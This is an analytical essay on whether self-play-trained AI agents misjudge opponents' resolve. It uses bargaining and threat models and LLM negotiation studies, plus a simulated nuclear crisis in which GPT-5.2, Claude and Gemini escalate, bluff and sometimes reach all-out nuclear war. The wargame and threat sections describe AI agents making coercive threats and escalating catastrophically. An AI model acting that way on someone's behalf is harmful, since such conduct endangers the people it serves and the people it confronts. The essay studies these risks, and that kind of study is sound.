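Evidence on whether such differences prevent deals is mixed. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reported that, with one exception, models generally closed more deals with models from their own series. GPT-4o, for example, did so in four of five simulated markets. More recent models seem to do better with models from other series. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, paired GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max with each other as buyer and seller to negotiate a quantity and a payment. All 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement.

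The terms were nevertheless very different from those that copies reached. The table shows each model's average share of the joint gain.

| Model | As buyer, with a copy | As buyer, with the other two | As seller, with a copy | As seller, with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 62% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 67% | 46% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 9% | 27% |

A firm that tested Qwen3-Max only against itself would expect its buying agent to take 90% of the gain, but the agent took about 60% against other companies' sellers. Qwen buyers did well in self-play because Qwen sellers conceded a lot, which made self-play a poor guide to how much unfamiliar sellers would concede. The firm would have lost money by this mistake but still made the deal.

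In one experiment, mixed pairs even did better than pairs of copies. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave two agents a shared supply of resources and separate private projects. The agents could talk before each purchase, but if their combined requests exceeded the supply, both got nothing. Where their goals conflicted most, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the best possible joint reward, against 63.7% for two Claudes and 68.2% for two GPTs. The mixed pairs' advantage came mainly from exceeding the supply less often. They did so in 10.6% of rounds, against 30.0% for two Claudes and 22.7% for two GPTs, but they didn't find the best joint plan more often than both kinds of copies.

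One plausible explanation for why these models did so much better than the 2021 agents is that they share a rough standard of fairness. Liang and Xu found that all nine models they tested moved the division closer to an even split than the theory of rational bargaining predicts. In Affonso's games between different models, demands mostly fell between 32% and 51% of the total, so two demands would rarely add up to more than the whole. If the models learned this habit from similar human text, it gives them a common standard, much as imitating human drivers may have done for the self-play drivers.

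If this explanation is right, they should do worse when there is no even split to fall back on, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Battle of the Sexes*, a game like the concert game, both players want to match but prefer different options. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that models unable to communicate chose the same option in only 47% of cases, about as often as two coin tosses would match. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models knew they were playing copies of themselves and beat the equilibrium benchmark in most two-player games, but even then open-weight models did worse than the benchmark in *Battle of the Sexes*.

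Further training could also remove the shared habit. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes language models trained as negotiators by reinforcement learning. When a single policy learned both roles through self-play, it reached a one-sided equilibrium that left the two sides worse off in total than before training. If companies train negotiators this way, today's high agreement rates may be a poor guide to how well those agents will bargain with each other.

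### Unknown payoffs

In their 2021 experiments, Stastny and colleagues assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, and their tit-for-tat agents relied on this knowledge during play. Most real negotiators don't have it. Without it, a norm-adaptive agent can't easily tell a partner with a different standard from a selfish one.

It also gives the partner a reason to lie. In the concert game, Ben gets 2 from Stravinsky. If he convinced Anna that he gets 4, the Stravinsky total would appear to be 6, against 5 for Bach, and even an agent that maximises the sum would agree to Stravinsky. An agent that expects exaggeration may then disbelieve an honest partner. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which asking for more brings a better deal if the other side accepts but makes refusal more likely.

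Earlier language models often failed to agree when payoffs were hidden. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) hid each side's payoffs from the other, and even copies of the same model agreed in only 19% to 61% of games, depending on the model. In Liang and Xu's experiment, every mixed pair agreed even though the seller didn't know how much demand the buyer faced. But the seller did know the formula for the buyer's profit and that demand was either high or low, which is far more than a government usually knows about an adversary.

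Telling agents what the other side wants solves only part of the problem. Yao and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 after showing each agent the other's projects. Joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, but the pair found the best plan in 50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9% before. With full information, the agents were more likely to stick to an early plan even when a better one was available.

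## How the assumption leads to misjudged resolve

In a crisis, the payoff that each side most needs to know is how much the other would lose by fighting. A self-play agent learned this from copies, whose losses were the same as its own. Two small models with illustrative numbers show how it could misjudge a stranger whose losses are different, and in which direction. They don't show how often real agents make this error.

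### A demand that copies would accept

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments would ever fight. Suppose two people can divide $100 if they agree on the shares, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon called these splits the bargaining range and proved that one exists whenever fighting is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. So if two rational sides fight, they have missed a deal that both would have preferred.

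To show how they could miss it, he modelled a crisis in which one side makes a demand and the other either accepts it or fights. Let the prize be worth 1, and let each side win a fight half the time. Fighting costs the agent 0.3 and its opponent $c$. The opponent expects $0.5 - c$ from a fight, so it accepts an offer $y$ when

$$y \ge 0.5 - c.$$

Fearon measured these costs relative to the stakes. An opponent's cost is low if a fight would do it little damage or if it values the prize highly, so a low $c$ means high resolve.

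In self-play, the opponent's cost is also 0.3. A copy accepts 0.2, so the agent learns to offer 0.2 and keep 0.8, which is the best response to a copy.

Now the agent meets a stranger whose cost of fighting is only 0.1. The stranger expects 0.4 from a fight, so it refuses the agent's offer of 0.2 and fights. The agent gets 0.2 on average, when it could have offered 0.4 and kept 0.6. The stranger gets 0.4 either way, so the agent bears the whole loss.

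A stranger whose cost of fighting is 0.5 expects a payoff of zero from a fight, so it would have accepted an offer of zero. The agent offers it 0.2, which the agent could have kept.

The agent can thus misjudge resolve in either direction, but the consequences are unequal. If it underestimates the stranger's resolve, the two fight. If it overestimates that resolve, the stranger accepts its offer and the agent never learns it could have had more.

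The agent's loss is largest when the stranger is only slightly more resolved than a copy. A stranger with a cost of 0.29 needs at least 0.21, so it also refuses 0.2, and the agent gets 0.2 when it could have had 0.79. Self-play creates this danger by rewarding the agent for demanding the most a copy would accept.

### A population of strangers

Suppose that strangers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. An offer of $y$ leads to a fight with probability $1 - 2y$, and the agent's average payoff is

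$$0.2\,(1 - 2y) + 2y\,(1 - y) = 0.2 + 1.6y - 2y^2,$$

which is highest at $y = 0.4$. The table compares four ways of choosing the offer.

| How the agent chooses its offer | Offer | Fights | Agent's average | Stranger's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a copy | 0.2 | 60% | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Knows how costs are spread | 0.4 | 20% | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Always splits evenly | 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
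| Knows each stranger's cost | 0 to 0.5 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that always offers half does better than one that assumes its opponents are copies of itself, even though the first agent knows nothing about them. But a fight doesn't prove that either side mirror-imaged, because even an agent that knows exactly how costs are distributed fights a fifth of the time. It accepts an occasional fight in order to get a larger share from most strangers. By Fearon's formula, its best offer would avoid all fights only if its own cost were at least 0.5.

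*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) provides some evidence from real bargaining agents, comparing several versions of one agent on replays of logged games. One version relied only on equilibrium theory, which predicts each side's share from how patient the two sides are. More patient opponents held out for more, but patience made far less difference than the theory predicts. The equilibrium version failed to reach a deal in about 30 to 34% of replays, and a version that offered even splits failed in about 20%. The final version, which used acceptance thresholds estimated from the opponents, failed in at most 0.15%.

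The equilibrium version made a similar mistake by expecting its opponents to reason about the bargain as it did, although this wasn't a test of self-play. The comparison probably makes the final version look better than it is, because about half to two thirds of the replays for the other versions used a model of the opponents to fill in answers missing from the logs. The even-split result is also a reason for caution about the table above, where splitting evenly is safe only because no stranger expects more than half from a fight.

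### Opponents of unequal strength

Copies are also equally strong. Suppose a stranger has the same cost as a copy, 0.3, but wins 70% of fights. It expects 0.4 from a fight, so it refuses an offer of 0.2, just as the more resolved stranger did. The agent now expects to gain nothing from fighting, because its 30% chance of winning only offsets its cost. It can't tell from the refusal alone whether the stranger is stronger than it expected or more resolved.

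Fearon illustrated this kind of error with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they conceded little, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, and its leaders knew how far their army had improved over the previous decade. A self-play agent would expect an even fight rather than a near-certain win, but like the Russians, it would base its demands on a wrong estimate of strength.

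### Why the agent can't just ask

Fearon showed that, in his model, asking a stranger what it would fight over doesn't reveal how determined it is. If the agent offered more to strangers who claimed to be determined, every stranger would make that claim, however much it would really lose by fighting. The agent would therefore make the same demand as if it had not asked, and face the same risk.

He found this problem in the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Such warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate.

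A signal is easier to believe when it is risky to send. A government that mobilises its troops risks a war, and one that wasn't prepared to fight might not take that risk. However, a signal like this may actually start a war.

Self-play could make such signals harder to read. If an agent's copies often mobilised as a bluff, the agent would learn to press on when an opponent mobilises, and it might do the same against an unfamiliar opponent that was prepared to fight. Mobilisation would then have a meaning shared only among the copies, like the private meanings self-play agents give to colour hints in Hanabi. No experiment described so far tests this.

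### Threats and the prior selection problem

In the demand model, only the agent misjudges its opponent. Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* describes a threat in which both sides can be wrong about each other. A threatener tells a target to hand over some resources or suffer a terrible punishment. Some threateners are bluffing, and others have committed themselves by making it impossible or very damaging for them to back down. The target can't tell which kind it faces.

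Suppose the target loses 3 if it yields and 10 if it is punished. If the target thinks the threatener is committed with probability $p$, it expects to lose $10p$ by refusing, so it yields only if $p$ is above 0.3. The target's prior is the value of $p$ it assigns before it has seen this particular threatener act.

Two laboratories now train separate populations. Half of the threateners in population A are committed, but only one in ten in population B. Targets in A learn to yield, so every threatener there makes threats, including the bluffers. Targets in B would refuse, and a committed threatener would then have to carry out a punishment it would rather avoid, so no agent in B makes threats. Once these habits have settled, no agent in either population sees a threat carried out.

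| Threatener | Target | Outcome | Target's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Threat, and the target yields | 3 |
| A | B | Threat, refusal, and punishment half the time | 5 |
| B | A | No threat | 0 |
| B | B | No threat | 0 |

When a threatener from A meets a target from B, each underestimates the other's resolve. The threatener expects the target to yield. The target thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the threatener is serious, so it expects to lose 1 on average by refusing, but it loses 5.

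In the reverse pairing, the threatener from B overestimates the resolve of a target from A. It makes no threat because targets in its own population would have refused, so it misses a concession this target would have made. This model therefore also allows errors in both directions, and again only one of them leads to a fight.

In Clifton's model, committed threateners carry out their threats when

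$$p_{\text{threatener}} > \frac{\text{loss from yielding}}{\text{loss from punishment}} > p_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{target}}$ is the target's prior and $p_{\text{threatener}}$ is what the threatener thinks that prior is. In the example, these are 0.1 and 0.5, and the ratio, 0.3, lies between them. If both sides use the same prior, the two inequalities can't both hold, so nobody carries out a threat.

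A shared prior can prevent the worst outcome, a threat that is resisted and carried out, even if the prior is wrong. If both sides wrongly believe that half of all threateners are committed, the target yields and there is no punishment. If both wrongly believe that hardly any are, there is no threat. Agents that trained together avoid the worst outcome because their expectations match, so good results in training are weak evidence that an agent's prior is right or that a stranger shares it.

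Clifton called this the prior selection problem. Several different priors may be reasonable, and nothing makes separate developers choose the same one. They may not even know which one they have chosen, since a neural network's "beliefs" may be only some complicated property of the network. They can't just average the priors that the agents report, because a target benefits from understating how seriously it takes threats. Clifton suggested that developers could agree beforehand on a rule for deriving the probability from evidence that both sides can see, at least for the most dangerous encounters. But if the shared prior is above 0.3 in this example, threats succeed every time, so the agreement prevents punishment but makes extortion profitable.

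The agents in the model may behave more predictably than trained networks would. Targets in B rarely see a threat late in training, so they could respond to one in almost any way, including by yielding. The model also assumes that a threatener can commit to its threat but can't prove that it has. If it could, the target from B would know that refusal meant punishment, and would yield. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments by AI systems could prevent recourse in high-stakes situations. For example, a committed threatener from A couldn't withdraw its threat after discovering that the target from B doesn't yield.

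### When the sides see different games

In the threat example, both sides at least agree on what the threatener and the target can do. Clifton noted that agents might disagree about the whole game, not just about probabilities. In 1977, Peter Bennett introduced a theory of such situations, which he called hypergames. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a collection of games, one for each player. Each game consists of that player's beliefs about who is taking part, what they can do and which outcomes they prefer.

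The standard example is the fall of France in 1940. Trencsenyi's *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) reconstructs the French and German choices, building on a study by Bennett and Malcolm Dando. In this reconstruction, the French command considered two German attacks, one on the fortified Maginot Line and one in the north, and considered reinforcing one place or the other. German commanders saw a third route, through the hilly Ardennes forest, where the French expected the terrain to prevent an attack. The table shows how good each outcome was for France, from 0 to 5. The reconstruction assumes that whatever was good for France was equally bad for Germany.

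| French choice | Attack on the Maginot Line | Attack in the north | Attack through the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the Maginot Line | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Reinforce the north | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Counter-attack in the Ardennes | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If we cover the last row and the last column, we see the game as the French command saw it. Reinforcing the north is then the equilibrium choice, and it guarantees at least a 2. In the full game it can lead to a 0, which is what France got. Preparing to counter-attack in the Ardennes would have guaranteed a 2 whatever Germany did.

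This is a two-player game with strictly opposed interests, where an equilibrium policy is supposed to be safe against any opponent. But the guarantee covers only moves included in the game the player solved. A self-play agent whose simulator leaves out one of the opponent's options has the same problem as the French command, and more training in that simulator won't fix it. Self-play agents are therefore a little less safe in zero-sum conflicts than the theorem suggests.

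Hypergame theory also defines mirror imaging precisely. Trencsenyi describes a first-level hypergame as one in which the players see the situation differently but don't know it, so each expects the others to share its options and preferences. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player realises that the others may see a different game. In the German attack, France was playing at the first level and Germany at the second. With the French view held fixed, the only explanation he found for the attack was that German commanders expected the French to reinforce the north.

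An ordinary self-play agent is usually at the first level, since nothing in its training suggested that opponents could see a different game. It would have no warning when they did, because a hypergame can look just like an ordinary game to the people in it, as *hypergames 101* points out. Trencsenyi and colleagues add that an opponent's choice can seem irrational to a player but make sense in the opponent's own game. The stranger who refused 0.2 would look irrational to an agent whose copies always accepted it. American analysts made the same mistake when they dismissed moves that seemed illogical to them.

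Hypergames can describe misjudgements that are hard to express as a wrong probability, such as failing to consider an option at all. But they are better at explaining a surprise afterwards than at predicting one. Trencsenyi's program started from what each side had done and searched for beliefs that would make those actions rational. This approach is vulnerable to the same hindsight problem as the inquiries into intelligence failures.

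### Whether this is only ordinary ignorance

A sceptic could say that all these examples show only that it is hard to deal with someone you know little about. One commenter on Clifton's post took roughly this view, arguing that problems of choosing a prior or an equilibrium arise only if the agents don't know who their partner is, and that even one well-informed agent would usually be enough for a fairly good outcome. The commenter preferred to talk about not knowing one's partner, partly because solutions that assume optimal agents won't work in the situations we face. Someone else replied that you can know a good deal about a partner and still fail to coordinate.

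The demand model allows a rough test of the objection. An agent that knows each stranger's cost has an average payoff of 0.75. If it knows only the distribution of costs, its average falls by 0.23, to 0.52. Assuming that every stranger is a copy lowers the average by only another 0.08, but it raises the share of meetings that end in fights from 20% to 60%. In this example, then, ordinary ignorance explains most of the lost payoff, as the sceptic argues, but the assumption causes most of the fights.

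Fearon argued that rational leaders with private information should distrust their own estimates, because they know the other side has information they lack. An agent that doubted its estimate of the stranger's cost would offer more than 0.2 to be safe. A self-play agent is confident in its estimate, which was right every time in training, so it has no reason to leave such a margin. Heuer made a similar complaint about analysts' confidence.

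Game theorists can fit some of this into standard models by treating each agent's training history as private information. Bayesian games are the standard way to model players who are unsure about each other. *Preservation of Misperceptions* notes that hypergames share some of the same philosophy, and that the better choice depends on the situation. A Bayesian model suits an agent that knows strangers vary but has the probabilities wrong, while a hypergame suits one that has never considered that strangers might differ from it.

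### Training with hidden costs

The demand model assumes that every copy has a cost of 0.3, but developers can instead draw each player's cost at random and hide it from the other player. Similar set-ups are common in research. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), for instance, uses a bargaining game in which each player has a private outside offer to fall back on and may reveal a rough signal of how good it is.

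The strongest objection to the argument is that an agent trained with hidden costs would learn that opponents differ in resolve. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a small language model trained this way through self-play. In its bargaining game, each player had a private target price, a private bottom line and one of three negotiating personas. The agent learned to guess the other player's persona before choosing its move, and its guesses became more accurate with training.

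The agent's guesses also improved its results. Playing in one seat against an agent without this training, it averaged 0.160 with its own guesses, 0.009 with random ones and 0.197 when told the right answer. The gain was smaller in the other seat, where it averaged 0.429 with its own guesses and 0.406 with random ones. It also earned the highest average reward in tests against agents that used other methods.

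But all those agents used the same underlying model and the same list of personas. During training, the agent scored a guess about the other player by how likely its own model would be to produce that player's next move if the guess were right. This worked because the other player was the same model. Like Self Other-Modeling, the method may fail with opponents who pursue their aims differently.

Training with hidden costs also helps only to the extent that the developer chose the right range. Suppose the copies' costs in the demand model are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4. The agent's best policy is to offer 0.3, which every copy accepts. Against strangers whose costs run from 0 to 0.5, it fights 40% of the time and averages 0.50. That is clearly better than 60% and 0.44, but the agent still fights twice as often as it would if it knew the true range.

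Some agents cope with opponents outside the range they trained on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a language model to sell to several buyers at once without seeing their budgets. It learned to probe the buyers instead of settling for the highest early bid, and it still did well when negotiating styles and budget distributions were new to it. This is encouraging, though only the seller was learning, so it wasn't self-play, and a failed sale does far less harm than a war. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), however, warns that an agent trained against a single fixed opponent may learn strategies specific to that opponent, even in a game where both sides have private values.

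Hidden costs in training therefore make the argument much weaker for agents whose developers have a good idea of the strangers they will meet. But in crises between governments, intelligence agencies have struggled to estimate the range of possible opponents.

### A copy as a first guess

It may also be reasonable for an agent to start by assuming that another AI system will behave like a copy of itself. Developers use similar methods and similar human data, and language models from different companies already tend to make compatible demands when an even split is available.

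A good guess can still lead to a bad demand if the agent leaves no margin for strangers who are slightly more resolved. Suppose strangers' costs are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.35, so that a copy's cost of 0.3 is exactly the average and about the best guess the agent could make. An agent that offers 0.2 fights half of them and averages 0.50. If it offered 0.25, it would fight none of them and average 0.75.

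Self-play might teach an agent to leave a margin in its offers if the copies were less predictable. When copies sometimes refuse an offer they would normally accept, the agent may find it worthwhile to offer a little more. The larger randomness bonus that helped in Hanabi might therefore help here too, although it could also make an agent so wary of erratic opponents that it concedes far too much.

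The guess is weaker for human opponents. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. He expects failures of information to be especially likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and people and AI systems analyse information differently. (How well language models forecast human resolve is a separate question, since they have at least read about people.)

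Even an exact copy may have different resolve if it acts for someone else. Suppose a union and a firm both use the same model to negotiate during a strike. Each agent can predict the other's bargaining style almost perfectly. But how long the strike lasts depends on the union's savings and the firm's unfilled orders, and neither agent can infer the other side's situation by examining itself.

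## Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had commercial language models lead rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis and asked each to forecast the other's next move before choosing its own. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the argument. The forecasts show whether a model expected too much or too little of its opponent, which bears on premise 2, and the results of the games bear on premise 3.

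The simulation says little about self-play itself. Nobody has shown that these models owe their forecasts to self-play, and they learned mainly from human text and human feedback. (Payne does use the word, but for test games in which a model met a copy of itself and learned nothing from the result.)

### How the simulation worked

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better nuclear forces and a cautious president, while the other had a larger army and a risk-taking leader.

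On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next action. It then announced a plan (its signal) and chose what to do (its action), which could differ from the plan. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first and react to it.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Most conventional military options were 10 points apart, while most nuclear ones were 50 to 150 apart. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Random accidents sometimes pushed a nuclear-level action one to three steps higher, and only the side that took the action knew this was an accident.

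The games test only how well the models predicted each other's escalation. This differs somewhat from predicting resolve, since a government can make alarming threats and then back down. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly, so the games gave rivals no instance of backing down to predict.

### What the models expected of each other

Payne calculated each error by subtracting the forecast from the actual action, so a positive average means a model underestimated its opponents. The table compares these errors with how far each model itself escalated on average. Some scenarios set a deadline, after which the side holding more territory won.

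| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts within 50 points | Own average action, no deadline | Own average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +43 | 59% | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 | 66% | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −55 | 51% | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents and Gemini overestimated them, while Claude's errors roughly cancelled out. Accidents, which affected 46 of about 650 actions, may explain a little of GPT-5.2's error, because they only escalate actions and no forecaster could foresee them.

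When GPT-5.2 led the cautious state, its briefing also warned that the rival leader's tolerance for risk was dangerously high, and GPT-5.2 repeated this in its own assessment in one game against Gemini.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. Wrong forecasts explain only some of this result, so it supports premise 3 less strongly than it seems to. Payne found that GPT-5.2 often identified that its rival was exploiting its restraint and still chose restraint, which is a different problem from misjudging an opponent. The scoring also penalized restraint, since the side that escalated less lost territory whatever it had forecast.

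### Whether GPT-5.2 was projecting

Payne argues that GPT-5.2 attributed its own way of thinking to its opponents, which he calls projection. His main example is how GPT-5.2 interpreted Claude's signals. At low levels of escalation, Claude usually did what it had announced, but in the middle of the scale it went further than its signal 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 wrote that this pattern "indicates poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude couldn't predict or control its own escalation. Payne thinks Claude exceeded its signals on purpose, and that GPT-5.2, which prioritized consistency, could not model an opponent that chose to be inconsistent.

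This is a plausible reading of one remark. But in another assessment of Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival kept the discretion to jump several steps "when it suits them". GPT-5.2 could therefore describe the jumps as deliberate, at least some of the time.

The forecasts allow a better test. If a model projects its own behavior onto others, its forecasts should be wrong by about the difference between their conduct and its own. In games without a deadline, Claude and Gemini averaged over 100 points more than GPT-5.2, so projection should lead GPT-5.2 to underestimate them by about that much. In games with a deadline, the three averages are so close that projection should cause almost no error.

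GPT-5.2's figures fit projection fairly well. About 80 of its 280 forecasts came from the game against its copy, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. If those forecasts were about right, GPT-5.2 underestimated the other two models by about 60 points on average. By a rough count, slightly more than half of its turns against them came in games without a deadline, so projection would produce an average error of 50 to 60 points.

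Claude's figures don't fit mirror imaging. It escalated steadily with or without a deadline, so it should have greatly overestimated the restrained GPT-5.2, yet its average error was close to zero. Overestimates and underestimates may have cancelled out, since Claude badly underestimated GPT-5.2 in several deadline games. But Claude's forecasts were also the most accurate of the three models' when the direction of the error is ignored.

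Gemini's figures don't fit projection either. In nearly all its games, it faced opponents that escalated about as much as it did, so projection would produce only a small error. Gemini instead predicted that they would go 55 points further than they did, which was probably also further than it usually went itself. It seems to have been suspicious of its opponents rather than to have assumed that they resembled it.

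Projection therefore accounts for one model out of three, but GPT-5.2 may simply have been optimistic instead, and Payne also describes its forecasts as wishful thinking. Deadline games could separate the two explanations. GPT-5.2's own average rose from 78 to 200 in those games, so its underestimates should disappear there if it was projecting but persist if it was optimistic. The average of +43 combines games with and without deadlines, but Payne has released his full results, so someone could check.

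Learned caution is another possibility. Payne suspects that training on human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to avoid aggressive output, though he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details. A model trained that way might be less likely to choose a nuclear strike and also less likely to write that someone else will. Its forecasts would then resemble its conduct because the same training shaped both, even if the forecasts were not based on its own behavior.

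A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 relied on its opponents' recent behaviour. The models saw a record of the last five turns, and forecasts based on such a record will be too low whenever the opponent is still escalating. Low forecasts could also have led to restrained actions just as easily as the reverse, because the models made their forecasts before choosing their actions, and a model that expects restraint from its opponent has less reason to escalate.

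The two leaders' profiles allow a cleaner test. Each model played both the cautious president and the risk-taking leader, with a briefing that roughly described the other leader. A model would forecast more escalation from its opponent when playing the cautious president if it relied on the briefing, but more when playing the risk-taker if it projected its assigned character onto the opponent.

The models' response to accidents is also evidence against a general habit of projection. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended. Payne found that models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. A model that had just had an accident and assumed its rival was like itself should have considered that the rival might have had one too.

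### When restraint looked like weakness

The worst misjudgements in the simulation concerned GPT-5.2. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude thought its resolve might be weakening. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy its opponent's cities, which scores 850, and won the game.

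Gemini twice underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would escalate. In a game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and on turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini forecast an all-out conventional war for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident escalated to full nuclear war. In another game, Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike, and an accident again escalated this to nuclear war.

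In each case, Claude or Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2's resolve by relying on its past conduct, much as Kent's staff relied on Moscow's caution in earlier crises. This was not mirror imaging. The record came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had a chance to recover later, so it was a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 would do when the alternative was certain defeat.

Claude might have done better by asking what it would do in GPT-5.2's place. When Claude played a copy of itself, the side close to defeat escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won, so Claude would probably have expected something similar from GPT-5.2 on turn 11 of the standoff. A player's own behavior can be a more accurate guide than an opponent's record if the opponent's situation has just changed.

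GPT-5.2's threats had encouraged its rivals to take it less seriously. Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), of which GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude 34. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of all threats.

### Games between copies

The three games between copies went very differently.

| Players | Scenario | First nuclear-level move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
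| Claude and Claude | A rising power challenges a declining one | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Allies watch for signs of weakness | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | A race for minerals with a deadline | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Each pair played a different scenario, so differences between the rows don't all come from the models, but one comparison holds the scenario fixed. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns, and neither went above 125. When GPT-5.2 played Claude, the game reached 575, a nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland, and ended after 19 turns. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only against itself here would have seen a long, tense and fairly safe crisis.

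Copies could also misjudge each other. Claude's game against itself was decided by the gap between the copies' choices on the last turn, when one chose a strategic nuclear threat, scoring 850, and the other chose a lesser threat, scoring 350. The copies had the same weights, but one led a rising power on the verge of defeat and the other a declining power that was winning. As with the union and the firm that use the same model, knowing how the other side reasoned wasn't enough to tell how desperate it was.

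### How much weight 21 games can bear

Turns within a game aren't independent, so 329 turns provide much less evidence than 329 independent observations would. The models' choices also vary from one run to the next. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put nuclear policy questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, asking each question five times with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. If Payne had rerun each game, some would probably have ended differently.

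The benchmark measures which actions models recommend for a state, not how they predict its opponent will act, so it doesn't test projection directly. But the results show that a model's own tendencies depend on the role it is given. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. A model whose recommendations change this much with its role has no fixed tendencies to project, so the comparison with a human analyst is less exact.

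Language models also tended to escalate in earlier wargames. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and others in which most models escalated conflicts among invented nations, suddenly and unpredictably. Payne cites a US-China wargame by Max Lamparth and others in which models were more aggressive than national security experts and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. An agent that treats all opponents alike will misjudge most of them, whether or not it thinks they resemble itself.

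### False consensus in language models

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral for the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's choices. They used four of Ross and colleagues' stories, including one in which a class votes on whether to write term papers alone or in groups.

The models nearly always chose the same option, so the researchers told each model which option it had chosen and asked what share of people would agree. When told it had chosen individual papers, Claude 3 estimated that 60% of people would prefer them. When told it had chosen group work, it estimated that 40% would prefer group work. The two answers are consistent, since the second also implies that 60% prefer individual papers.

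But the researchers define both figures as support for individual papers, so Claude 3's estimate fell by 20 points when its assigned choice changed. GPT-4's estimate was about 60% either way.

On that definition, Choi and colleagues found that all four models showed the effect, each in three of the four stories, and generally more weakly than people do. Asking a model to reason repeatedly could reduce the effect. The evidence is limited because a model that has just read "you chose this" may be reacting to the prompt rather than to a preference of its own. GPT-4 also chose individual papers in all 40 trials when free to choose, but predicted that only about 60% of people would do the same.

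A game against a single opponent comes closer to mirror imaging. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models from 2024 and 2025 play a version of rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. One program followed a rule that resembles a common human habit. It repeated its move after a win, and after a loss it switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The other followed a stranger rule, repeating its move after a loss and switching after a win to the move that its last move beats.

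Both programs are easy to beat once a player notices the rule, and on average, people beat both. The language models beat the program with the human-like habit by 4.5 wins but lost to the other by 6.4.

An agent that expected every opponent to have the human-like habit would produce this pattern. Suppose the strange program has just won with rock. The agent expects rock again and plays paper, but the program plays scissors and wins. If the program has just lost with rock, the agent expects paper and plays scissors, but the program plays rock again and wins. The models' losses were much smaller than this rule would produce, and only three of the six models clearly fit the pattern, so they had at most a weak tendency to play this way. Expecting opponents to behave like people is also a natural result of learning from human text.

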